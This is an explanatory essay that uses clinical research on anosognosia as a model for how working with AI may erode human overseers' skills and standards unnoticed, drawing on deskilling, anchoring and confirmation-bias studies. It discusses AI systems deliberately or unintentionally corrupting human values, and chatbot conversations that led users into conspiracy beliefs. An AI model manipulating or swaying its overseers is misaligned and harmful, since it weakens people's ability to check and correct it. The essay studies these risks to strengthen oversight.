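# Overseeing AI That May Impair Its Overseers' Judgment: Methods from Medicine

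## Why people can lose judgment without noticing

Some people who are paralyzed on one side after a stroke insist that they can still move that side, and some people with severe memory loss say that their memory is fine. Neurologists call this anosognosia, meaning that the condition itself impairs the patient's awareness of their deficit or illness. The patient's account is then a poor guide to what is wrong, so doctors check it against what relatives report, what the patient can do in a test, and what the patient was like before. People who supervise AI systems may face a related difficulty. Working with a system could weaken the skills they use to check it, or shift the standards they hold it to. They would then have to look for these changes using the same judgment that had changed.

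*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes a man with damage to the right side of the brain who complained of no deficit and did not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out his right, and when asked whether he could move the left, he grabbed it with his right hand and shook it vigorously. After the researchers stimulated his organ of balance by changing the temperature in his ear canal, he was fully aware of his deficits, as were two other patients with the same trouble.

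### Anosognosia, denial and ignorance

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in 1914 for two patients who did not know, or seemed not to know, that they were paralyzed on the left side (*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*). Clinicians have since applied it to unawareness of blindness, memory loss and language disorders. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, reserve the word for patients who are unable to become aware of a deficit. They distinguish it from defensive denial, in which a patient knows about the deficit at some level but is unwilling to face it, and from indifference, in which a patient may be fully aware of the deficit but not troubled by it.

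Anosognosia differs from ordinary ignorance. A person whose high blood pressure has never been measured lacks a fact that a measurement would supply. In anosognosia, the fact is available but makes no lasting difference. McGlynn and Schacter retell the case of a 30-year-old man who claimed to read the newspaper, although a bullet through the back of the head had left him completely blind. Asked what was in it, he replied, "As always, about the war." When someone asked him to read aloud, he said he was not in the mood, had a headache, or found the room too dark.

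Anosognosia is harder to distinguish from denial. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn argued that the unawareness was a psychological defence. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before, and according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* they found that patients with anosognosia had more often coped by denial than patients who knew about their deficits. The main argument against them is that a psychological defence should be equally common after strokes in either hemisphere, and anosognosia is not. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) cites reported frequencies of 28% to 85% after strokes in the right hemisphere and 0% to 17% after strokes in the left.

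That asymmetry is probably weaker than it looks, because left-hemisphere strokes often damage language and anosognosia is usually assessed by interview. In *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) report signs of anosognosia in 40% of 33 left-hemisphere patients, using a test built on drawings. Perhaps a better argument against the idea that patients are protecting themselves from bad news is that they can deny one deficit while admitting others. One 76-year-old woman in McGlynn and Schacter's review freely admitted that she had a bad memory and a paralysed left arm, but denied that her left leg was paralysed.

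Even so, some patients behave as if part of them knows, denying the paralysis but avoiding tasks that need the paralysed limb. Others admit the paralysis only in words. One woman told her doctor, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am", but when someone asked soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said no. Langer and Bogousslavsky conclude that a strict division between the organic and the psychological may be somewhat artificial. Whether the cause is organic or psychological, people who have to rely on the patient's account get a wrong one.

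### Experiencing, acknowledging and appreciating a deficit

A person can be unaware of a deficit in several ways. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, distinguish failing to experience the deficit as it happens, failing to acknowledge having it, and failing to appreciate its consequences for daily life. The first failure concerns sensation, and the other two concern belief.

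A patient can notice a failed movement without believing that they are paralysed, or know that a limb is weak without recognising what the weakness prevents. One who has lost the sense of where the arm is might feel nothing when it fails to rise, and still work out from other evidence that it is paralysed. Another might notice every failed movement vividly but never form the belief, because the experience leaves no lasting trace. An 89-year-old woman, examined six months after a stroke, correctly rated the strength of her left elbow and hand at zero out of ten and her left leg at two. Yet she used a wheelchair and insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would let her.

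The number of patients counted as having anosognosia depends heavily on where the examiner draws the line. The scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986 gives 0 to a patient who mentions the disorder after a general question, 1 to one who reports it only after a question about the strength of the limbs, 2 to one who admits it only after a demonstration, and 3 to one who never admits it. Baier and Karnath applied the scale to 128 recent stroke patients. Twelve of them, or 9%, scored 2 or 3. Another seventeen scored 1, and counting them would have more than doubled the total, but sixteen of the seventeen had named a more pressing symptom first and acknowledged the weakness as soon as they were asked about it. Beccherle and colleagues report that estimates of how common anosognosia is after right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54.1%, depending on the method.

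### Why asking the person does not work

People normally discover that they have lost an ability by comparing what they expected with what happened. They try to lift an arm, it stays down, and they notice the mismatch. Brain damage can disrupt this comparison at several points. In one theory that Langer and Bogousslavsky review, patients never form the intention to move, so they have no expectation for events to contradict. In another, the brain areas that control a movement overlap with those that support awareness of it, and the remaining planning activity makes patients falsely believe they have moved. If so, one injury can take away both the ability and the means of noticing its loss. No single theory explains every case, and several mechanisms probably act together.

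People can also fail to notice a gap in what they see because their mind fills it in. In a 1962 experiment that McGlynn and Schacter describe, Warrington studied 20 patients who were blind in one half of the visual field. She flashed figures so that only half of each fell where the patient could see. All eleven patients who did not know about their blindness reported seeing complete figures, while none of the nine who knew did.

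Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) argue in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* that many people with Alzheimer's disease judge themselves by what they used to be able to do, because they don't update their view of their abilities after recent failures. Their best evidence is a study in which patients predicted their performance more accurately after taking a test, but had returned to their original estimates an hour later. The patients could monitor themselves during the task but did not retain what they had learned. Lenzoni and colleagues call this mnemonic anosognosia. They distinguish it from an executive form, in which the monitoring itself fails, and a primary form, in which the brain no longer brings the relevant information together.

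Asking patients after they recover does not help much either. Weinstein and Kahn found that once their patients had become aware of their deficits, most could not remember having been unaware of them.

Self-reports can also understate a person's abilities. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies and describes a pattern, though far from a uniform one, in which people early in a decline often report more trouble than tests can find, while people further along report less than they have. So a worried person may be less impaired than a confident one, and nobody can tell how large a deficit is from how much the person complains.

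Medicine instead checks the patient's present self-assessment against evidence from outside it. A caregiver can rate the same abilities, and the difference between the two ratings, called a discrepancy score, measures the patient's unawareness. An examiner can test the patient's performance. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes a bedside interview in which the examiner says, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" A patient who denies the paralysis but admits missing the hand scores 1, and one who denies the paralysis and doesn't admit missing the hand scores 2. Clinicians can also compare the patient with their own past, since decline can only be judged against an earlier level.

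All of these can mislead. For instance, Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who repeat the same interview may learn which answers the examiner expects, and then appear aware when they are not.

### The overseer's version of the problem

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system does or produces and can correct, reject or stop it. Overseers include programmers who review AI-written code before merging it, doctors who decide whether to accept an AI system's reading of a scan, and raters whose choices between two answers are used to train the next model. They all depend on their evaluative capacity, which is the skills and standards they use to judge whether something is correct, good or safe. Their standards are what they require of an output before accepting it, including how they weigh competing qualities such as thoroughness and brevity.

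An overseer has no brain lesion, so anosognosia is a model only for the structure of the problem, in which something changes a faculty that the person also needs in order to notice the change. The threefold distinction applies fairly naturally to overseers, who might not notice errors as they occur, might notice some but not accept that their checking has got worse, or might accept that and still feel safe signing off alone.

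Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a broader form of this worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (GreaterWrong, 2018). Machine-learning systems tend to fail in situations unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has tuned to produce a mistake. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in either case.

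Dai's first problem is unintentional corruption of human values. An AI system that is honestly trying to help could put people in situations so new, or give them power so quickly, that their values no longer apply or give more or less random answers. It could offer options that are irresistible to some part of human motivation, such as more powerful versions of addictive games. A system that keeps searching for what people most want may in effect be searching for adversarial examples against their values. When people ask it for moral arguments, it may produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

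The second problem is deliberate corruption by people or AI systems that gain from changing what others value. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values, which gives a learning system a clear goal. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would seriously hinder the person's own moral development.

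One commenter thought the analogy weaker than it looks. The commenter agreed that quick intuitive judgments would go badly wrong in strange environments, but argued that people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which ought to let them detect when they are facing an adversarial example. Explicit reasoning has, after all, generalised to settings far from the ones humans evolved in.

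Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and sometimes people are so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where humans alone had already defeated this safeguard, and doubted that it would hold against stronger optimisation. The respondent came to think, on balance, that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too.

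Both sides argued by analogy, without measurements, and evidence about how AI systems actually affect the people who check them is a separate matter. But their disagreement is close to the clinical one. The respondent's safeguard is a comparison that a person makes in their own mind, and it works only while at least one side of the comparison is intact. Another commenter argued that if people can never identify the inputs that corrupt their values, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are immune. I think medicine largely resolves this dilemma, because other people can identify an error that the affected person cannot, as they did with the woman who insisted that she could climb stairs.

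### Lost skill and a shifted standard

An overseer who starts letting more faulty outputs through may have become worse at spotting faults, or more willing to accept outputs that look doubtful. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology for yes-or-no judgments, can separate these possibilities, provided someone else has established which outputs are faulty.

Let H be the share of faulty items that the overseer rejects, and F the share of sound items that the overseer also rejects. Then

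d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The model assumes that each item gives the overseer some impression of faultiness, and that the overseer rejects an item when this impression is stronger than a cut-off. It also assumes that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound items and one for faulty items. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a positive value means the overseer wants more evidence before rejecting an item.

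| Overseer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 2 | 0 |
| With less skill | 0.69 | 0.31 | about 1 | 0 |
| More lenient | 0.69 | 0.07 | about 2 | about 0.5 |

For the lenient overseer, z(0.69) is about 0.50 and z(0.07) about −1.48, so d′ is 1.98 and c is 0.49. Both the lenient overseer and the less skilled one miss 31 faults in every hundred, but the less skilled one also rejects nearly a third of the good work because they have become worse at telling sound work from faulty. The lenient overseer can still tell the difference as well as before but has raised the cut-off for calling work faulty. Practice at finding faults might therefore help with lost skill but would do little for leniency.

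Overseers may not notice either change in themselves, because a fault they miss looks to them like a sound output. The usual summary figures, such as overall accuracy, can also hide the change from everyone else. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the overseer at the start judges 840 outputs correctly and misses 8 faults. The lenient overseer judges about 918 correctly and misses 15 or 16 faults. Overall accuracy rises even though the number of missed faults nearly doubles.

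Whether it *is* an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In that batch, sound items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. In this model, the original cut-off is best if a missed fault does 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection, and the lenient cut-off is about right if a missed fault does only 7 times as much. H and F do not show which of these is true.

Whoever labelled the items "faulty" was also applying a standard. Suppose an overseer comes to care more about fluent prose and less about exact figures. The overseer will start rejecting different items, and d′ measured against the old answer key will fall, as it would if the overseer had lost skill. The fall is good evidence of lost skill only if the overseer and whoever wrote the key still agree on what counts as a fault.

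## How working with AI changes overseers' skills and standards

### Skills that fall out of use

An overseer's skill could fade simply because software has taken over the work that kept it sharp. The best evidence of this in working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced software for spotting adenomas near the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to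 give doctors time to get used to the system.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the earlier period and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the later period. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall could be slight or very serious. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had 27.6 years of experience. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they had expected a small effect at most and had assumed that experience would give some protection.

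The software may not have caused the fall. All four centres adopted it, so the researchers had no comparison centre without AI, and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes finding an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, which makes it more likely. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found the odds of detection about 31% lower, but they did not adjust for workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The heavier workload alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas.

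Detection also fell further at centres where it had started higher, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. But a centre that does unusually well for three months will usually do worse in the next three anyway, so chance would produce some of this pattern.

It is also unclear what the doctors lost, if they lost anything. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma. It leaves out how many patients had one and how often doctors removed harmless tissue, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity or criterion. The doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, searched less carefully, or left more doubtful growths alone. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before, but these were so rare that the data would also fit a rise or fall of nearly half. Because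 the researchers worked from examination records, they could not tell whether the doctors had noticed any change in themselves.

Patients may well have benefited when the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at results with the software on could therefore see an improvement while its doctors' unaided ability declined. That decline would matter for oversight if doctors who find less on their own also catch less of what the software misses. This is plausible, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure it.

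Experiments that give people AI help at random can rule out a change in workload as the cause. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments online with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. The group that had the assistant solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the group that had worked alone. The assisted group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%, even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

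Part of that gap probably came from a design flaw that the researchers point out. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had help, so the people left in the unaided group may have been better at fractions to begin with. For the second experiment, the researchers first tested everyone on easy problems without help and used those scores to decide whom to drop. The gap shrank, with people who had had help solving 71% of the problems and people who had worked alone solving 77%. The first group skipped 10% and the second 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap than the second. People who had had help solved 76% of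 the problems and skipped 8%, while people who had worked alone solved 89% and skipped 1%.

How people used the assistant may matter a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. All these groups had done about equally well at the start. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

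The people who worked alone had also just practiced on 11 problems, which could explain much of the gap. Experienced overseers already have the skill, so the concern for them is whether they would lose it through disuse. A 15-minute session of fraction problems cannot determine that.

The skipping is perhaps more relevant to oversight, since checking someone else's work is tedious and easy to cut short. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI system finishes tasks in seconds, people's sense of how long a task should take shifts, and unaided work starts to feel harder. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, some overseers would cut their checks short even though they could finish them, because their standard for how much effort a check deserves had changed.

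### Whether the losses last

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, so the effect might have worn off within the hour. Budzyń and colleagues covered about three months, but their doctors kept using the software on other days throughout. Finding out whether the old detection rate comes back would require testing doctors again after a period without any AI.

Some longer-term evidence comes from students. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still performed worse later. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a study of people learning a game, in which those who could get AI help whenever they wanted were still behind weeks after the training ended.

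Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, said the students knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one of them explained. When they faced a difficult position, they clicked for help anyway. Unlike patients with anosognosia, they were aware of the problem, but a person can know that a habit is harmful in general without being able to tell how much harm it has already done.

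It is unclear how much of this applies to experts. A student who relies on AI may never learn the skill, and so will still lack it weeks later. An expert who has lost a skill through disuse may or may not recover it after a few days of practice.

### Judgments that move toward the AI's answer

AI can also change a judgment while someone is making it, by giving them an answer to start from. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied it by collecting more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people read each excerpt and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "getting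 back to normal" or "mistrust or skepticism".

One group worked without suggestions. Another saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the excerpt, headed "suggested tags". Others saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, or found GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers also repeated the test of the list without the note, using labels from Llama 3.1, and tried GPT-4's list on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

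The suggestions had a large effect. For the New York excerpts, the table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

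Researchers often use labels like these as an answer key for testing AI models. Schroeder and colleagues therefore scored GPT-4 against both sets using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the labels in the key and adds fewer others. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions in a plain list. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

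With suggestions, annotators also found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with only 4 without suggestions. In the labels, that motive went from one of the rarest to one of the most common.

The annotators also agreed with one another more, because they had all seen the same suggestions. Researchers usually treat agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, so an organisation that checks its overseers by comparing them with one another could easily conclude that their work had improved.

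The annotators would probably have said that the suggestions helped. On the New York excerpts, those who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers than those who worked alone, and they thought they could better explain the community's concerns. But they took longer, spending between 66 and 79 seconds on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 without, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

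To test whether annotators were still paying attention, Schroeder and colleagues included two questions that nearly everyone in an earlier group had answered the same way. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, and the failure rate did not change significantly when they had suggestions. This is some evidence that they were still reading the excerpts. But checks this easy would catch only gross inattention, and suggestions could have swayed every borderline decision without changing the failure rate.

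It's unclear whether the change was for the worse, because the task has no agreed right answers and even people working alone often disagreed. Some annotators may have overlooked labels in the list of 20 and rightly added them after the AI suggested them. It's also unclear whether the annotators' own standards shifted, because the suggestions were on the screen the whole time. Showing such a shift would require removing the suggestions and checking whether the annotators still labelled as GPT-4 did.

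### Errors that reviewers let through

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that does have right answers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

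People who had to supply the right figure caught fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's criterion for rejecting a figure, with little or no loss of sensitivity. An organisation could therefore unintentionally make its overseers more lenient by making rejection more tedious than acceptance.

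Attitudes to AI seemed to matter as well. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week or more earlier, those more favourable to AI missed more errors, while sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. This is only a correlation, and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey. Still, it could be a practical problem if the people who volunteer to oversee AI are those who enjoy working with it.

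Participants who saw three wrong figures in a row at the start were hardly more suspicious of the next seven than those who started with three correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a possible remedy: giving people more time and access to outside sources. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right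 on 75% of the questions.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' own research tended to make them more confident in its answer. This happened even among the 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants grew more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims. For example, if an answer contained four correct facts and a wrong conclusion, a careful participant could confirm all four facts and become more confident in the conclusion.

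Some of that confidence was reasonable, since the AI was right three times in four. But after all that research, participants got 73% or 74% of the questions right, no better than GPT-4 alone. Ten other people who never saw an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers who did. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers did any harm, but the people who saw those answers seem to have gained little from them and done little to improve on them.

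Showing people both sides may be a safeguard. In an earlier experiment with 192 crowdworkers, Recchia and colleagues had an AI model argue for each of the two answers before some participants questioned it. These participants were no more accurate overall, but they did better when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Knowing the subject should help more. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found signs that participants had answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy works well as long as people know things the AI does not. The models in these experiments date from 2023, and overseers have far fewer such advantages over today's models.

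### Opinions and beliefs

Influence on opinions is harder to establish, because a person can write something without coming to believe it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with the help of AI models that favoured a particular opinion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that the models shifted the opinions expressed in the finished texts. They class this as a distortion of action, since the text may not express what the writer values. Jakesch and colleagues made a stronger claim in their title, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The difference matters for overseers because a reviewer who accepts an AI system's wording in one report can still return to their own opinion when they write the next one alone, unless that opinion has changed too.

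People may also pick up an AI system's biases. Beck and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot (2024) for the finding that interacting with biased AI can amplify people's own biases more than interacting with other people does. This could become a feedback loop if developers train new systems on those people's judgments.

People might resist such influence if they noticed it, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality, and for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

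Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, made up 0.076% of the total. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 700, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most showed no regret and kept their beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their own values. Many of them had sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

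Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted value judgments in this sample, but their method could hardly have found any. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person whose values shifted over months. They could also recognise a distortion only if the user complained about it to the chatbot in the same conversation. Someone who has taken on an AI system's values has no reason to complain, because nothing is wrong by their new values. The method could therefore detect a change in values only after the person had at least partly recovered from it.

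The result also applies only to that week's sample. Sharma and colleagues evidently found some cases of distorted value judgment in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, since they report ratings for them. Users rated those cases well below average, but they rated conversations in which they had adopted a distorted belief above average, which suggests that they had not noticed the distortion. This matters wherever developers train AI systems on users' approval.

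None of these conversations involved overseeing AI. The potential for distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which are the most like oversight. The researchers also filtered out purely technical conversations as irrelevant before they began the analysis. Their figures would probably not include a programmer who approved bad code because the AI had explained it well.

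That filter follows from how Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. In their example, people who have GPS are not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. By that test, it matters if overseers lose the ability to check an AI system, because they can't rely on that same system to check itself.

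### Trained overseers and everyone else

Of these studies, only the one by Budzyń and colleagues followed trained people doing their own jobs. It found that after a period of using AI, experienced doctors detected less when they worked without it, but it did not establish the cause. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues that observed confirmation bias in computational pathology, where software helps to examine tissue samples.

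The evidence for the other effects comes from people with less training or less at stake. Liu and colleagues studied adults recruited online, who did worse after brief AI help and, in two of the three experiments, gave up significantly more often. The deficits that lasted for weeks were in students. Crowdworkers moved their labels toward the AI's and let more errors through when rejecting them took effort. The freelancers who grew more confident in wrong answers were mostly working in fields they didn't know. The distorted beliefs and regretted messages came from general users of a chatbot.

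Experts might well do better on some of these tasks. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules, which is where expertise should help most. Schroeder and colleagues also think specialists may be less prone to anchoring. But decades of experience did not obviously protect the doctors in Poland. Some overseers are also crowdworkers themselves, including many of the people who label data for training and testing AI systems, so the evidence on anchoring applies fairly directly to them.

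The biggest gap is that none of these studies tested whether working with AI changes what trained overseers find acceptable in a way that persists after the AI is gone.

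## Reports from other observers

Overseers who cannot tell whether their own judgment has changed may need someone else to tell them. Dementia clinics use an informant, usually a relative who knows the patient well, and doctors calculate a discrepancy score by comparing the informant's account with the patient's. The method is simple and widely used, but it depends on the informant's account being accurate.

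### The Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia

In *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (1995), Migliorelli and colleagues tested one such questionnaire on 73 people with Alzheimer's. The Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia (AQ-D) has 30 questions about how often the patient has particular difficulties. Some are about memory, thinking and everyday tasks, and the rest are about changes in interests and mood.

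Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues (2024), in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, explain the scoring. The patient answers on Form A. The caregiver answers the same questions about the patient on Form B, without knowing what the patient said. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "always", so each form has a total between 0 and 90. The examiner then calculates

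AQ-D score = caregiver's total − patient's total

A positive score means that the caregiver reported more trouble than the patient, and a negative score means the reverse. It matters that the caregiver has not seen the patient's answers, because a woman who has just heard her husband say that his memory is fine might exaggerate his problems to correct him, or understate them to avoid embarrassing him.

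Suppose a patient's total is 18 and her husband's is 52, which gives her a score of 52 − 18 = 34. She would count as unaware in several earlier studies, which classed scores above 32 as unaware, scores up to 14 as aware and most of those in between as borderline. But if her husband was exhausted and marked ten of the difficulties one step too severe, his total should have been 42 and her score 24, so his exaggeration alone would have moved her from borderline to unaware.

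A little algebra shows why. Let T be the patient's true level of difficulty, u the amount by which the patient understates it, and b the amount by which the caregiver overstates it. The score is then

(T + b) − (T − u) = u + b

The score is the difference between the patient's and the caregiver's ratings, so it doesn't measure how much trouble the patient actually has. It combines both people's errors, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed. Errors can also cancel. A patient who underreports memory trouble by 12 points and overreports mood trouble by 12 points scores zero, even if the caregiver is right about everything.

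The cut-off is partly a matter of choice. Tondelli, Ballotta and their co-workers used no borderline category and counted everyone who scored 14 or more as unaware. Fourteen of their 60 patients reached that threshold. Individual scores ran from −30 to 38, but positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out, so the average was only 0.9 despite large disagreements between some patients and their caregivers. Nine patients scored below −14, meaning they reported far more trouble than their caregivers did.

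Starkstein and colleagues (2006) used the questionnaire in a study of 750 patients to develop a procedure for diagnosing anosognosia. *Anosognosia Is a Significant Predictor of Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that they found it in about a third of patients with mild dementia. This later study used the same procedure on 154 patients twice, one to four years apart. Between the two assessments, 32 patients developed anosognosia, and 17 who had it at the start no longer had it at the end. The researchers suggest that these 17 may have learned from repeatedly running into their limitations. But the score depends on two people, so it could also have fallen because some caregivers' ratings had become less severe.

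### Comparing informants with clinicians

Another way to measure awareness is to have a clinician judge it. *Evaluation of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2012) compared this method with the AQ-D in the same patients. Among mild cases, 17.3% had anosognosia according to the AQ-D and 13.6% according to the clinician; among moderate cases, 55.8% and 44.2% did. The two methods agreed fairly well on individual patients, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But they disagreed more often about patients who were more disabled in daily life.

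Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, found a correlation of 0.61 between the AQ-D and a clinician's rating in 27 patients. The clinician interviewed both the patient and the caregiver, then scored the patient from 0 to 2 on four points, such as whether the patient understood the reason for the visit. A caregiver who exaggerated could therefore have raised both scores.

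de Ruijter, Schoonbrood and colleagues, in *Anosognosia in dementia*, reviewed 46 articles and found no consensus on the best method. For routine use they recommend the same clinician's scale together with a shortened AQ-D.

### When the informant is wrong

Researchers sometimes treat the informant's answers as the truth about the patient. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* calls them the "standard-of-truth". Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, point out that anxiety, depression, personality or burden of care could distort the informant's answers.

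Burden seems to matter most. Simone, McKniff and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Caregiver Burden and Mood Symptoms on Informant-Reported Functional Abilities*, studied 183 older adults living at home, 69% of whom had healthy cognition. An informant rated how well each person managed everyday activities, and also answered questions about their own mood, anxiety and burden. Reported impairment had a correlation of .606 with the informant's burden, but only −.350 with the person's score on cognitive tests. (The minus sign means that people with worse scores had more reported impairment.)

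The researchers then built a statistical model in two steps. In the first step, the older adults' cognition and depressive symptoms explained about 13% of the variation in reported impairment. Adding the informant's mood, anxiety and burden in the second step raised this to about 37%. The coefficient for cognition shrank from −.309 in the first step to −.136 in the second, where the coefficient for burden was .521.

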